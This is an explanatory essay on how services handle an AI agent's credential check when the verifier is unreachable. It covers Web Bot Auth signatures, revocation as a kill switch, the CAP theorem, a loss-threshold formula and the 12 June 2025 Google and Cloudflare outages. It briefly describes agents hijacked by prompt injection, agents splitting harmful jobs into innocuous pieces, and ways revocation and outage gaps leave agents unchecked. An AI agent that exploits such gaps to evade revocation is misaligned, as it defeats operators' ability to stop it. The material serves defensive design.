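# Fail-open and fail-closed rules when an AI agent's verifier is unreachable

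## How a service checks an AI agent, and how the check can fail

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on other people's systems. It may read a web page, call a tool, book a flight or pay a bill. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator. The relying service is the website, tool or company that must decide whether to let the agent act.

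A relying service often knows nothing about an agent in advance, so it looks for a credential, which is signed data or a signing key that the agent uses to show who it is or what it may do. To check the credential, the service often needs help from a remote party, called the verifier. For example, it may have to fetch a public key from the operator's website or look up in a registry whether the credential is still valid. The result of the check, called the verdict, is valid, invalid or no answer. If there is no answer, the service still doesn't know whether the credential is valid, and it needs a rule for handling the agent's request.

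Until recently, websites could check little more than an automated visitor's network address and its User-Agent, a line of text in each request in which the software names itself. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that both are unreliable. Anyone can copy a User-Agent, and addresses on cloud platforms have layers of ownership, so an address on a published list reveals little about who is currently renting the machine. An operator could instead share a secret password with each site, but that is practical only for a few partners.

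*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests cryptographically. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Google has since begun to sign some of its own agent's requests. Its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises site owners to keep checking IP addresses as well.

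### One signed request

In both cases, the signing scheme builds on the same standard for signed web requests. Web Bot Auth, which Google is testing, adds the rules for finding the right key. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, is still drafting it, so details may well change. Meunier, of the network company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the current text, which the IETF has listed as a working-group document since 1 September 2026.

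Suppose an agent requests a page from an online shop. Its operator has already generated a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key, and the operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed path on the operator's own website. For each request, the agent signs a few chosen parts of the message, which must include the shop's domain name and the address of the directory. It then sends three extra headers. One carries the signature. Another lists the signed parts, when the signature was made and when it expires, and a fingerprint of the public key. The third, Signature-Agent, gives the URL that leads to the key directory.

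The shop reads the URL and looks for a stored copy of that directory. It has no copy for an unfamiliar agent, because it learns the URL only when the request arrives, so it fetches the directory on the first request. The shop then picks the key whose fingerprint matches, checks the signature and the expiry time, and keeps the directory for later requests. The operator's reply suggests a cache lifetime, which is how long the shop should keep the copy. The sample directory in the draft has a lifetime of one day.

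For security, the shop has to store each key together with the URL where it was published. If it stored keys by fingerprint alone, a dishonest agent could sign with a key that the shop had fetched from one URL while claiming to come from another, and the shop would credit the request to the wrong party. The impersonated party could not detect this, because the shop would never contact its directory.

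The check ends in one of three outcomes, which Meunier and Major call verified, invalid and unverified. These correspond to the verdicts valid, invalid and no answer. Meunier and Major use "verifier" for the site that checks the signature, and the remote party in their scheme is whoever hosts the key directory. The shop decides what to do with each outcome. Google suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can send the page first, check the signature afterwards, and count a bad result against the caller's future requests. That is reasonable for a page view but much less so for a bank transfer.

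Many sites will never run these steps themselves, because a company that handles their incoming traffic, such as Cloudflare, does it for them. According to Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, an operator submits the URL of its key directory for approval and signs its requests once Cloudflare has verified the bot.

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that URL signed the covered parts of the message. It does not prove who operates the agent, that the agent means well, or that anyone authorised what it is asking for. If the signature covers only the shop's domain name and the directory URL, it does not even prove that the agent signed this particular request, because an eavesdropper can copy the signature and attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare advises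 short intervals and says a minute is often enough.

### Keys, and news of revocation

The fetch in the shop example returned a key for checking the agent's signature. Keys seldom change, so one copy works for later requests from the same agent. But revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, can happen at any time. It doesn't change the credential itself, and a record from yesterday can't show that a credential was revoked this morning.

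*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment protocol from the company ChainIT. An agent can produce a valid signature after the person behind it has lost the authority to spend the money, so the protocol treats "status freshness" as a condition separate from the signature. It sorts transactions into risk tiers, and the tier determines whether a stored record showing no revocation is recent enough or the service must make a live query.

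A service can check a credential without a network connection if the credential is signed and the service already holds the key needed to verify the signature. It can check a Web Bot Auth request this way once it has cached the key directory. It can also check a signed token, which is a short statement of identity and permissions with an expiry date, using standard software libraries. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tokens of this kind for agents. An opaque token is a random string that means something only in the issuer's database, so the service has to contact the issuer every time or use a stored copy of the issuer's last reply.

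Offline checking is fast and works during outages, but it can't detect anything that happened after the service obtained its copy. Suppose a service fetches a key directory at nine in the morning and caches it for one day. At ten, the operator discovers that someone has stolen the private key and deletes the public key from the directory. The service can keep accepting the thief's signatures until nine the next morning, because they are still mathematically valid under the cached key.

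Removing a key from the directory deactivates it only as stored copies expire. Meunier and Major write, "It is not a revocation mechanism, and this document does not define any." The protocol gives operators no way to alert the services that hold their old keys. The only faster measure Meunier and Major name is a short signature lifetime. This helps against an eavesdropper who has copied a signed request, but it does little against a thief who has the private key, since the thief can sign new requests as fast as the old ones expire. They also advise against relying on manual key rotation as the only means of revocation, so a deployment that follows their advice has to find another means outside the protocol.

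Research on delegation, where one agent passes part of its authority to another, addresses part of this problem. *VERA* (2026), a design for revoking authority in chains of delegation, requires that a relying service be able to check a revocation from signed evidence it already holds. It also aims for each revocation to name the single act of delegation that someone has withdrawn, so that an agent that still has authority by another route stays active. Signed evidence lets a service confirm that a revocation is genuine, but the service must still receive that evidence, and one that loses its connection at noon holds only what it had at noon.

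### Revocation as a way to stop an agent

For an ordinary website login, late revocation is mostly a problem of stolen accounts. An AI agent can also go wrong in the middle of a task without any theft, for instance by following instructions hidden in a web page it reads (a prompt injection). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists detected injections, corrupted memory, abnormal patterns of calls and leaked credentials among the events that should trigger revocation, and rates revoking an agent's access as harder than removing a departing employee's. By the time an agent goes wrong, it may be active at a dozen services that have no contact with one another. Its operator can try to shut it down. If the operator is slow, unwilling or locked out, the remaining option is for the services to stop admitting the agent, and a revocation that reaches all of them does this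 in one step.

Several groups have proposed identifiers and credentials for AI agents. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose an ID for each running instance of an agent. They compare it to the process ID that lets an operating system single out and restrict one program. An ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which matters when an agent has split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. The paper also calls for tools to issue, verify and revoke certificates about agents, but leaves open when a certificate should stop being valid.

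In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) writes that cancelling an agent's current credentials is not enough if its identity survives in other systems that could issue new ones, so the signal to delete the agent has to reach every connected system. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call revocation a "legal kill switch" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. In their architecture, once a counterparty receives the revocation or the credential expires, the counterparty refuses the agent, whether or not the agent cooperates.

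Drake takes the opposite view on who should hold such a switch. His registry gives each agent a permanent identity that no official role may revoke or erase. If a registrar, one of the firms that enrol agents and issue their tokens, loses its accreditation, its agents may move to another registrar and keep operating. The disagreement is limited, because tokens in Drake's scheme still expire and any relying service may still refuse an agent. However, no central party can withdraw the identity itself. This protects against abuse of that power, but it is a loss if the agent is dangerous.

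Under all of these schemes, revocation works only on agents that identify themselves. Meunier and Major state that their protocol is for honest clients that want recognition, and nothing in it prevents an operator from abandoning one URL and setting up another. An agent can also leave its requests unsigned and arrive as anonymous traffic, which sites already receive in bulk. Revocation is therefore mainly useful when a well-meaning operator has lost control of an agent, or when the wrong person has obtained its credential. It is a strong remedy in those cases, but only at services that receive revocation updates. While a service cannot reach its source of updates, revocation has no effect there.

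### How an answer goes missing

"Unreachable" covers a range of faults. For Web Bot Auth the fetch of a key directory can fail in these ways:

- The name system of the internet (DNS) fails to turn the directory's domain name into a network address.
- The service has an address but cannot connect, or the two ends fail to set up encryption.
- The directory is slow and the service stops waiting. Some limit is necessary, because without one a deliberately slow server could tie up the service's connections.
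- A reply comes back that is of no use: an error code, a redirect to another address (which the draft forbids services to follow automatically), a malformed file, or a proper directory that lacks the matching key.
- The service's own limits block the fetch. The agent chooses the URL, so a hostile agent could point the service at an enormous file or at a machine inside the service's private network. Meunier and Major advise caps on file size and on the number of keys, and a ban on fetches to private addresses.

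A proper directory with no matching key differs from the other cases in this list because the operator did reply and may have removed the key on purpose. Under the draft, such a reply can therefore replace a stored copy, while a failed fetch leaves the copy unchanged. In either case, the service cannot verify the current request's signature unless it already has the key from another source.

A check can fail even when every machine is working. Meunier and Major warn that an operator that protects its whole website against bots may also block the services trying to fetch its keys. Mismatched versions can also cause failures. Cloudflare's documentation states that its check fails if the Signature-Agent header uses the format of later drafts, and Google's guide describes signed requests in that later format. Read literally, the two pages imply that a correctly signed Google request could fail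 at Cloudflare because of a difference in punctuation, although Cloudflare may well handle Google's traffic separately.

How far a fault spreads depends on where it occurs. If a shop's own DNS settings are wrong, or its firewall blocks outgoing connections, that shop cannot check any agent whose keys it has not stored, but the same agents still pass their checks elsewhere. If an operator's key directory goes down, no service whose stored copy has run out can check that operator's agents, while other operators' agents are unaffected. Meunier and Major tell implementers to expect such failures to happen together. The widest outages come from shared components, such as a status registry that many issuers use or a company that checks signatures for many websites. When one of these stops, many services become unable to check many agents at the same time.

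A timeout looks much the same to a relying service whether the fault is local or remote. The service can usually tell which by testing whether fetches from other directories still succeed, but this test does not show whether other services are having the same trouble.

When the check gives no answer, whatever the cause, the service applies one of three rules. A service that fails closed refuses the agent, one that fails open admits it, and one that fails stale acts on the last known answer.

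The terms come from general engineering, and companies combine the rules. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that, after two global outages late in 2025, its teams had reviewed how its critical products behave when a dependency breaks. They now prefer the last known good configuration wherever one exists, and otherwise choose case by case between failing open and failing closed. If its bot-detection system receives a data file it cannot read, it keeps using the old file, and if the old file is missing too, it fails open so that customers' sites stay up. Cloudflare was dealing with its own configuration files, not agents' credentials, but the same order of preference applies to credentials too. Failing stale works only if the service has an earlier answer in its cache, so it must either refuse or admit an agent it has never met before.

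## Why neither refusing nor admitting is always right

Refusing and admitting are each sometimes wrong when the verifier is unreachable. One can prove in a few steps that improving the service alone cannot produce a rule that is always right.

### Two cases that look the same

Suppose a shop checks credentials against a remote registry and loses its connection at noon. At 12:10 an agent presents a credential. In the honest case, the credential is still good. In the theft case, the agent is a thief using a copied credential. The operator learned of the copying at 12:08 and revoked the credential at the registry at 12:09.

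1. The shop can base its decision only on what it has: the request, its own records, the time, and the registry's silence.
2. The registry has recorded the revocation, but nothing from the registry has reached the shop since noon. If the thief sends the same request that the real agent would have sent, the shop has exactly the same information in both cases.
3. The same rule applied to the same information gives the same result. The shop therefore admits the visitor in both cases or refuses it in both.
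4. Admission is a mistake in the theft case, and refusal is a mistake in the honest case.

Deciding at random does not help. If the shop admits with probability q, it wrongly refuses the real agent with probability 1 − q and wrongly admits the thief with probability q. These two error rates add up to one whatever q is, so the shop can only trade one for the other. Waiting for the registry to come back does not help much either. An agent that needs a seat on tonight's flight loses it whether the shop refuses now or answers tomorrow.

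Step 2 assumes that the thief behaves like the real agent. If the thief instead orders forty gift cards at three in the morning, the shop should treat that as evidence of theft. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because real agents also place strange orders.

A stored reply of "valid" doesn't remove the problem. If the shop got that reply at 11:50, the registry could have revoked the credential since then. But if the stored reply is "revoked" and revocation is permanent, the shop can keep refusing that credential through any outage without risk of error.

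### The CAP theorem

In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch proved a more general result of this kind, the CAP theorem, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. The letters stand for three guarantees that a system spread over several machines might offer. Consistency means that once a write finishes, every later read returns the new value or a newer one. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that the other two guarantees still hold when the network loses any number of messages. The theorem, which Eric Brewer had conjectured in 2000, is that no web service can offer all three.

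The proof divides the machines into two groups and supposes that every message between the groups is lost. A client writes a new value in one group, and the write finishes because availability requires a response. Another client then reads the value in the other group. The machines there can't distinguish this history from one in which nobody wrote anything, so they return the old value, which breaks consistency.

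For credentials, the write is a revocation at the registry and the read is the shop's check. A shop that fails closed gives up availability, and one that fails open or fails stale gives up consistency. The match isn't perfect, because a refusal is itself a response to the agent, but the read here is the lookup of the credential's status, which a shop that fails closed leaves unanswered. Gilbert and Lynch mention two trivial systems that each provide one of these properties. One never returns a wrong value because it ignores all requests, and the other always responds because it returns the initial value every time. Failing open goes further than the second system, since it also admits agents for which the shop never had a value.

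Without a clock, a machine cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one. If it must always respond, it cannot guarantee correct answers even in periods when every message arrives. With a clock and a known limit on delivery time, it can wait for one round trip, determine that the message is lost, and fall back on the best value it has. Such timeouts confine errors to outages, but Gilbert and Lynch prove that no algorithm that must always respond can eliminate them, even with clocks.

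The theorem also limits the party that revokes permissions. If a registry made each revocation wait until every service had confirmed it, it could guarantee that no service acts on an outdated permission. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a paper on revoking agents' permissions, points out that a single offline participant then makes the process hang or fail open. The *ACGreGate* paper (2018), which presents an access control framework for applications with several copies of a database, describes the same difficulty. If the copies must always agree on permissions, an application that tries to change one during a network failure has to stop until the network recovers. While a revocation waits for confirmations, it offers little protection against a thief.

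In the CAP theorem, a wrong answer and a missing answer are both broken guarantees, but the theorem doesn't include how much harm either one does. The choice between refusing and admitting depends on that harm.

### The case for refusing

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Under this principle, nobody has access until the system finds a reason to grant it.

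Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to make it refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon complains. A flaw in a mechanism that looks for reasons to exclude tends to make it let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. They were writing about design errors, but the reasoning also applies to outages. The operator of a wrongly refused agent has a reason to call the shop, but a wrongly admitted thief does not.

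The argument is somewhat weaker for AI agents than for the office workers of 1975. An agent that meets a refusal may buy from another shop, and its user and operator might never report the refusal. The shop would then see the mistake only as lower sales.

Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that refusing access can cause harm. They count "unauthorized denial of use", where an intruder keeps a legitimate user out, as one of three kinds of security violation. They also warn that immediate withdrawal of access "may severely disrupt the user", and say that their principles "serve best as warnings". The principle of fail-safe defaults is therefore a reason to refuse by default, but a service's designers can depart from that default if they have a good argument.

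Several recent designs for controlling agents make refusal the rule. *Faramesh* (2026) requires an explicit permit from a control layer before an agent can act, and never counts a crash, timeout or network failure as a permit. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), which stands between an agent and the cloud systems it controls, treats a credential as revoked whenever it cannot reach the revocation service. This rule is meant to stop an attacker from cutting off the broker in order to use an old, compromised certificate. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) deals with the related question of whether a withdrawn permission can still produce effects somewhere. It does not treat a missing answer as a success, even after a timeout, exhausted retries, a majority vote or the agent's own assurance that it has stopped.

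*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) states the fail-closed rule most explicitly. Its design puts a policy checker in protected hardware on the machine that runs the agent, so that machine refuses actions, not a relying service. Once in each policy period, which is 60 seconds in the paper's healthcare example, the checker must renew its attestation, a remote confirmation that it is running the right software with the right policy. If more than one period has passed since the last attestation, the checker denies every action until it can renew. Sharma states that in safety-critical, regulated settings, halting an agent is "strictly preferable" to letting it act under a policy that may be out of date.

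Sharma's evidence is a model check, in which a program works through every state that a simplified version of the system can reach. The model had one agent, three possible actions and at most five policy versions. The program found 324 distinct states and no path by which a forbidden action received a permit. This is reasonable evidence that the logic has no flaw at that scale, but the model leaves out several agents acting at once. Sharma leaves tests on real hardware to future work, including measuring how quickly the system halts when the network fails. The claim that halting is better than continuing is a judgement about the harms of each, which a model check can't test. The paper's case study, on a cut in the safe dose of a cancer drug for children, estimates how many toxic recommendations an outdated policy would allow, but not how much treatment a halt would delay.

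Even this rule allows some stale decisions. A policy change that arrives just after an attestation may take up to 59 seconds to take effect. At the 500,000 actions an hour in Sharma's example, that delay allows up to about 8,200 actions under the old policy. An emergency signal can shorten the wait, but it travels over the same network, so it doesn't help in an outage.

The speed of AI agents strengthens the case for refusing, because a wrongly admitted agent can do far more damage than a wrongly admitted person before anyone notices. A person who misuses a login makes perhaps one request a second, or 60 in a minute. Parakhin calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second would make 6,000 in a minute, and that one running at the scale of a large cloud service could make 600,000.

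Refusal protects only if it comes before the action. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes denial before an action from denial after it, where the system lets the action run and withholds the result. If the action is a bank transfer, the money has already been sent by the time the system withholds the result.

### The case for admitting

Most agents that present a credential are probably what they claim to be. In 2026 data from DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, PerplexityBot had the highest impersonation rate of any known agent, with nearly 2.4% of the requests in its name fraudulent. At that rate, a shop that refused all such requests during an outage would turn away about forty genuine ones for each fraudulent one.

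The problem is worse for automated visitors in general. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) finds that the rates of benign and malicious automation differ by only half a percentage point across the interactions it analysed. If both rates are much larger than that gap, an automated visitor the shop knows nothing about is nearly as likely to be malicious as benign. HUMAN Security, like DataDome, sells bot detection, so both companies have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. Their figures are compatible, because DataDome's covers only visitors that use one well-known name, while HUMAN Security's covers all automation. The claim that most agents are legitimate may therefore be true of named agents but not of anonymous ones.

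A further argument for admission is that outages are usually accidents, so a silent verifier is no sign of an attack, but the rarer attacks can cause most of the damage. *Annual Report Trust Services Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers 44 reported incidents at trust service providers, the companies that issue and support electronic signatures and certificates. Of these, 28 were system failures, 10 were human errors and 6 were malicious. The six malicious incidents accounted for 571 million of the 618 million user hours lost, or over 92%. Six incidents is a small number, though, and a single large one could dominate the total. Half of the national bodies reported no incidents, so the counts are probably incomplete.

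The cause of an outage is also a poor guide to whether a particular credential is good. In one of ENISA's anonymised examples, a provider hit by ransomware disconnected all its systems as a precaution, but the attack had not reached its trust services and it did not have to revoke any certificates. Conversely, a thief can use a previously stolen key during an outage caused by a faulty disk.

Scale is a stronger argument for admitting agents. If the shop admits agents during an outage, it wrongly admits only the few bad ones that turn up. If it refuses them, it wrongly turns away every good agent, and so does every other service that depends on the same verifier. Two large outages on 12 June 2025 affected many services at once in this way.

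A service that cannot tell which users to refuse may have to refuse all of them, even without an outage. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

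Web browsers have long faced a similar problem when they ask a remote responder whether a website's security certificate is still valid. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers fail open, going ahead with the connection if the responder does not reply. This keeps websites reachable when a responder breaks down, but it is also one reason why revocation is rarely effective for web certificates. A service that always fails open during outages should expect its revocations to be similarly weak.

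The last argument for admission is that refusing an agent in the middle of a task can do more harm than refusing it at the start. Refusing its first request loses a sale, while refusing it at the seventh step of ten can leave a customer with a flight and no hotel, or a company with half of its records moved to a new system. Perez compares stopping an AI system to pressing the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man lay caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders walked past the button, and he later died. But the button stops the steps at once, so pressing it without cause can injure riders. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can come to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez observes that laws of this kind rarely specify what a safe state is.

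Some measures can reduce the harm of a halt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build ways to redirect an agent without ending its whole task, with a series of steps from slowing and pausing it to terminating it. It also makes whoever controls the environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary, because stopping the agent does not undo them. But a relying service often sees only one step of a longer task and may not know that its refusal will leave the rest unfinished.

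A service should not always let a running task finish, because exempting running tasks from the check gives extra time to an agent that a prompt injection has hijacked.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The arguments for refusing and for admitting both depend on how likely the credential is to be bad and how much harm each mistake does, and a short calculation combines these factors. Let p be the probability that the credential is bad, given all the information available to the service, including that the verifier is unreachable. Let L be the harm from admitting a bad agent and G the loss from refusing a good one. The calculation assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

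If the service admits the agent, it loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. If it refuses, it loses G with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)G. Admitting is better when

pL < (1 − p)G.

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(L + G) < G, and so

p < G / (L + G).

The service should admit the agent if p is below this threshold and refuse it if p is above. The impossibility argument still holds, because the service can't tell the honest case from the theft case, but it can choose the mistake that does less harm on average.

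Suppose a shop makes $1 of profit on a typical order, and a bad agent can cost it $1,000 in stolen goods. The shop should admit an agent only if it thinks the chance of a bad credential is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Chance that the credential is bad | Expected loss from admitting | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 0.1% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $0.99 |
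| 2.4% | $24.00 | $0.98 |

The bottom row uses DataDome's figure for PerplexityBot. Although more than 97% of those visitors are genuine, the shop should refuse them all if it can't check them, because one bad agent costs a thousand times as much as one lost sale. When 2.4% of visitors are fake, admitting them makes sense only if L is less than about 41 times G.

DataDome's figure applies to a shop that can identify an agent only by its name, which anyone can copy. A shop that still holds the operator's public key can check the signature itself and lacks only up-to-date information about revocation. Its p is then the chance that someone has stolen or misused the key and that the operator has revoked it since the shop's last update. That chance is probably far smaller than DataDome's figure, though no source gives a measured value for agents.

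The threshold also depends on G. If refusing an agent halfway through a task would leave $50 of work to undo, the threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. The same shop, still facing a 2.4% risk, should then admit the agent. The escalator example uses the same calculation, counting the danger of an abrupt stop as part of the harm from refusing.

Services will find it hard to estimate the formula's input p from their own logs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proposes a third category, "unevaluated", for actions on which the system reached no verdict. A service that counts these as compliant will overestimate its agents' reliability, and one that counts them as violations will underestimate it. All requests that arrive during an outage are unevaluated, so the logs contain the least information about the period for which the service needs p. An attacker who can cause the outage also raises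 p, and an estimate from normal days will then be too low.

Harms that can't be undone, such as a fatal dose, fit badly into L. Parakhin notes that revoking a credential does not revoke knowledge, so an agent that has read fifty private records still has them. Giving such harms a very large L in practice reduces the formula to "always refuse". With L at $10 million and G at $1, for example, the threshold is one in ten million, and no service can estimate p that finely. A better reason to refuse is that the service can usually correct a refusal by admitting the agent when the verifier returns, while it can't undo a disclosure. But some refusals also cause permanent harm, such as a missed filing deadline or a missed dose that a patient needed within the hour.

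The formula also treats each request separately and adds up the expected losses. An admitted bad agent can come back thousands of times in a minute, so L should cover everything it could do before the verifier returns, not just a single order. Losses from refusals also build up. A shop that refuses one agent's order loses $1, but a payment company that refuses every agent for six hours may lose its customers for good.

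Finally, the formula adds L and G as if the same party bore both. Often the shop loses the sale when it refuses an agent, while the account holder loses the money when the shop admits a thief's agent. A shop that counts only its own losses will set L too low and admit agents that the account holder would want it to refuse.

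## What two outages on 12 June 2025 showed

Real outages show the harm of each mistake better than an invented shop does. On 12 June 2025, faults at Google Cloud and Cloudflare left requests worldwide without an answer from the systems that normally checked them. Both companies published detailed accounts of what happened next, but neither gave a figure for the losses.

### Google Cloud: a check that crashed

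Google Cloud rents out computing power and software, which customers' programs use by sending requests to interfaces called APIs. Google checks that each request is authorised and within the caller's quota, a limit on usage. A program called Service Control does part of this checking. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status notice from Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments were affected that day, reprints Google's incident report explaining how Service Control failed.

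On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The rollout caused no failures because the new code ran only when a policy used it. On 12 June, at about 17:45 UTC, such a policy was added with some fields blank. The code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Google copies quota policies to every region within seconds, so the same crash loop began everywhere.

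Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had a "red button", a switch for turning it off, which was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first, but the large region us-central1 took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's public status page, so customers got the first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

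The outage disrupted companies that had no part in causing it. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption at the software-hosting company. Persona checks people's identities for other businesses, and its *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists verifications among the affected services. A business that relied on Persona could therefore lose its identity checks because of a blank field in a Google quota policy. Programs already running on rented machines were less affected. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, Google reported no direct effect on existing infrastructure resources, while requests to start or change something often failed.

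To callers, the outage looked like the result of a fail-closed rule, but Google describes no decision to refuse requests when Service Control stopped working. Requests failed because they had to pass through Service Control, which had crashed. Even if nobody chooses a rule for missing answers, the order of steps in the code sets one. A crash in the checker blocks requests if the service waits for the check before responding, and lets them through if the service checks only after it has responded.

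Google ended the outage by letting requests through without the faulty check, according to its initial analysis, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Google has since promised to split Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks.

This is easy to defend for quotas. If quota checks lapse for an hour, some customers exceed their allowance, and Google can bill them or slow them down later. Refusing requests for an hour would cut off service to customers around the world. In the earlier formula, L is small and G is very large, so the threshold for admitting is close to 1.

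An identity check is different, because admitting the wrong caller could expose a customer's files. Service Control checked quotas and policies, not the identities of AI agents, so Google's promise is weak support for failing open on an agent's credential. The two kinds of check can be hard to separate in a running system. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis June 12 2025* (2025) found that the fault also hindered Google's Identity and Access Management, which decides what each user and program may do. Google's published promise does not specify which checks will fail open.

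### Cloudflare: three products without their data

At 17:52 UTC, seven minutes after Google's crashes began, Cloudflare staff noticed that new devices could no longer register with one of the company's security products. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) traces the fault to Workers KV, where many Cloudflare products keep their settings and login data. Workers KV holds copies of data in many locations, but one central store has the authoritative version, and part of that store ran on another company's cloud. Hartman and Desai don't name the company, though the timing points to Google. Cloudflare had earlier removed a storage provider while redesigning the system, which left a gap in its backup coverage.

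During the outage, 90.22% of requests to Workers KV failed. Most of the others succeeded because their data was already cached. Cloudflare says the outage lasted 2 hours 28 minutes, although its timeline shows 2 hours 36 minutes between the first failed registrations and the end of the impact.

Cloudflare Access, which guards companies' internal applications, refused every login that depended on a person's identity. Hartman and Desai state that Cloudflare designed it to fail closed when it can't fetch a policy or a user's identity. Gateway, which filters the traffic that a company's staff send to the internet, also failed closed. Its proxy looks up the user's identity and device state for each action, and without that data it would have had to let traffic bypass customers' rules.

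Cloudflare made Turnstile fail open instead. Turnstile protects public websites from bots by giving each visitor a challenge and then a token, which the website sends to Cloudflare for validation. When these requests began to fail, Cloudflare used kill switches to turn them off so that visitors could proceed. Bots still had to pass the challenge to get a token, but Cloudflare could no longer guarantee that each valid token worked only once, so an attacker could have reused one. Hartman and Desai describe this as a possibility and report no case of it.

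| Component | What the check needed | Response to the failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Service Control | Quotas and policies | Crashed; staff later bypassed the new check | API errors worldwide |
| Access, logins by people | The user's identity and the customer's policy | Failed closed | 100% of these logins failed |
| Access, logins by machines | A token, certificate or network address | Kept working | None reported |
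| Gateway's proxy | The user's identity and the device's state | Failed closed | Users could not connect |
| Turnstile | Whether a token was valid and unused | Staff turned off the failing calls | A valid token could work more than once |

The different harms at stake explain much of the contrast. Access and Gateway protect private systems, where one wrong admission can do serious damage. Turnstile protects public pages, where refusing requests would have turned away ordinary visitors and admitting them mostly risked some extra automated traffic. Turnstile also lost only part of its protection. A service that checks agents could fail open in the same limited way if it kept verifying signatures and skipped only the checks that need the remote party.

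That doesn't make it safe to admit visitors on every page that uses Turnstile. A ticket seller may use it to stop a buyer's software from taking every seat, which reusable tokens could allow. Cloudflare applied its switches to the whole product, although the harm from a reused token varied by website.

The updates that companies' staff directories send to Access, such as the removal of someone who has left, also failed during the outage, and some companies may have had to send them again by hand. Under a fail-open rule, a dismissed employee whose removal had not gone through could have logged in, but Access was refusing all identity-based logins.

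### Why machines could still log in

Several kinds of Access login that involve no human user kept working while every identity-based login failed. A program could still present a service token, which is a secret issued to it in advance, or use mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection authenticate with certificates. Rules that customers had written to admit particular IP addresses also kept working.

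Hartman and Desai do not give the reason, but it probably depends on where the data was stored. To admit a person, Access had to fetch that person's record from the failed store. A server can check a certificate offline, like other signed credentials, and an IP address arrives with the connection. A service token is only a string, so Access must have compared it with something, presumably data it could still reach.

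Two agents running the same software could therefore have had opposite results that afternoon. Access would have admitted one that logged in with a service token and refused one that went through an employee's login, though nobody had decided that the first was less dangerous. A company that sets up agents should find out which of their credentials depend on a remote lookup, because that may determine which agents keep running in an outage.

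A stolen service token would have worked as well during the outage as before it. Cancelling one may have been difficult because logins to Cloudflare's Dashboard, the website where customers manage their settings, were mostly unavailable. Cloudflare's management API still worked, so a customer with a key for it could have used that instead. Hartman and Desai report that no changes to Access policies were lost, but they don't say how quickly a change made during the outage took effect.

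Whether a login survived also depended on how often the service repeated the check. People who used Gateway only for encrypted DNS lookups and already held a valid token could continue until they had to refresh it. People whose traffic went through Gateway's proxy lost service even mid-session, because the proxy needed the store for each action. A service that checks an agent once, at the start of a task, will interrupt fewer tasks during an outage than one that checks every step, but will take longer to detect a revocation.

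Some customers use Access to log the commands their staff type on remote servers, and sessions already in progress stopped saving those logs. If an AI agent had been working in such a session, nobody could have checked the log afterwards to see what it did. A relying service that lets agents continue through an outage should therefore keep its own record, stored independently of the verifier.

### An emergency switch that needed the failed store

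WARP, the program that connects a customer's laptops and phones to Cloudflare's network, has an emergency override for disconnecting those devices. The override would have been useful when the service they were connecting through was refusing traffic, but it relied on Workers KV and so was unavailable.

Turnstile's kill switches and Google's red button were independent enough of the faults to work, though Google needed 40 minutes to apply its button everywhere. An automatic rule applies from the first failed check, while a manual switch helps only after people have noticed the fault, agreed on its cause and reached the controls. At Cloudflare, staff took 14 minutes from the start of the incident to combine several separate alerts into one. An agent making 100 calls a second, the rate in Parakhin's example, would make 84,000 calls in that time.

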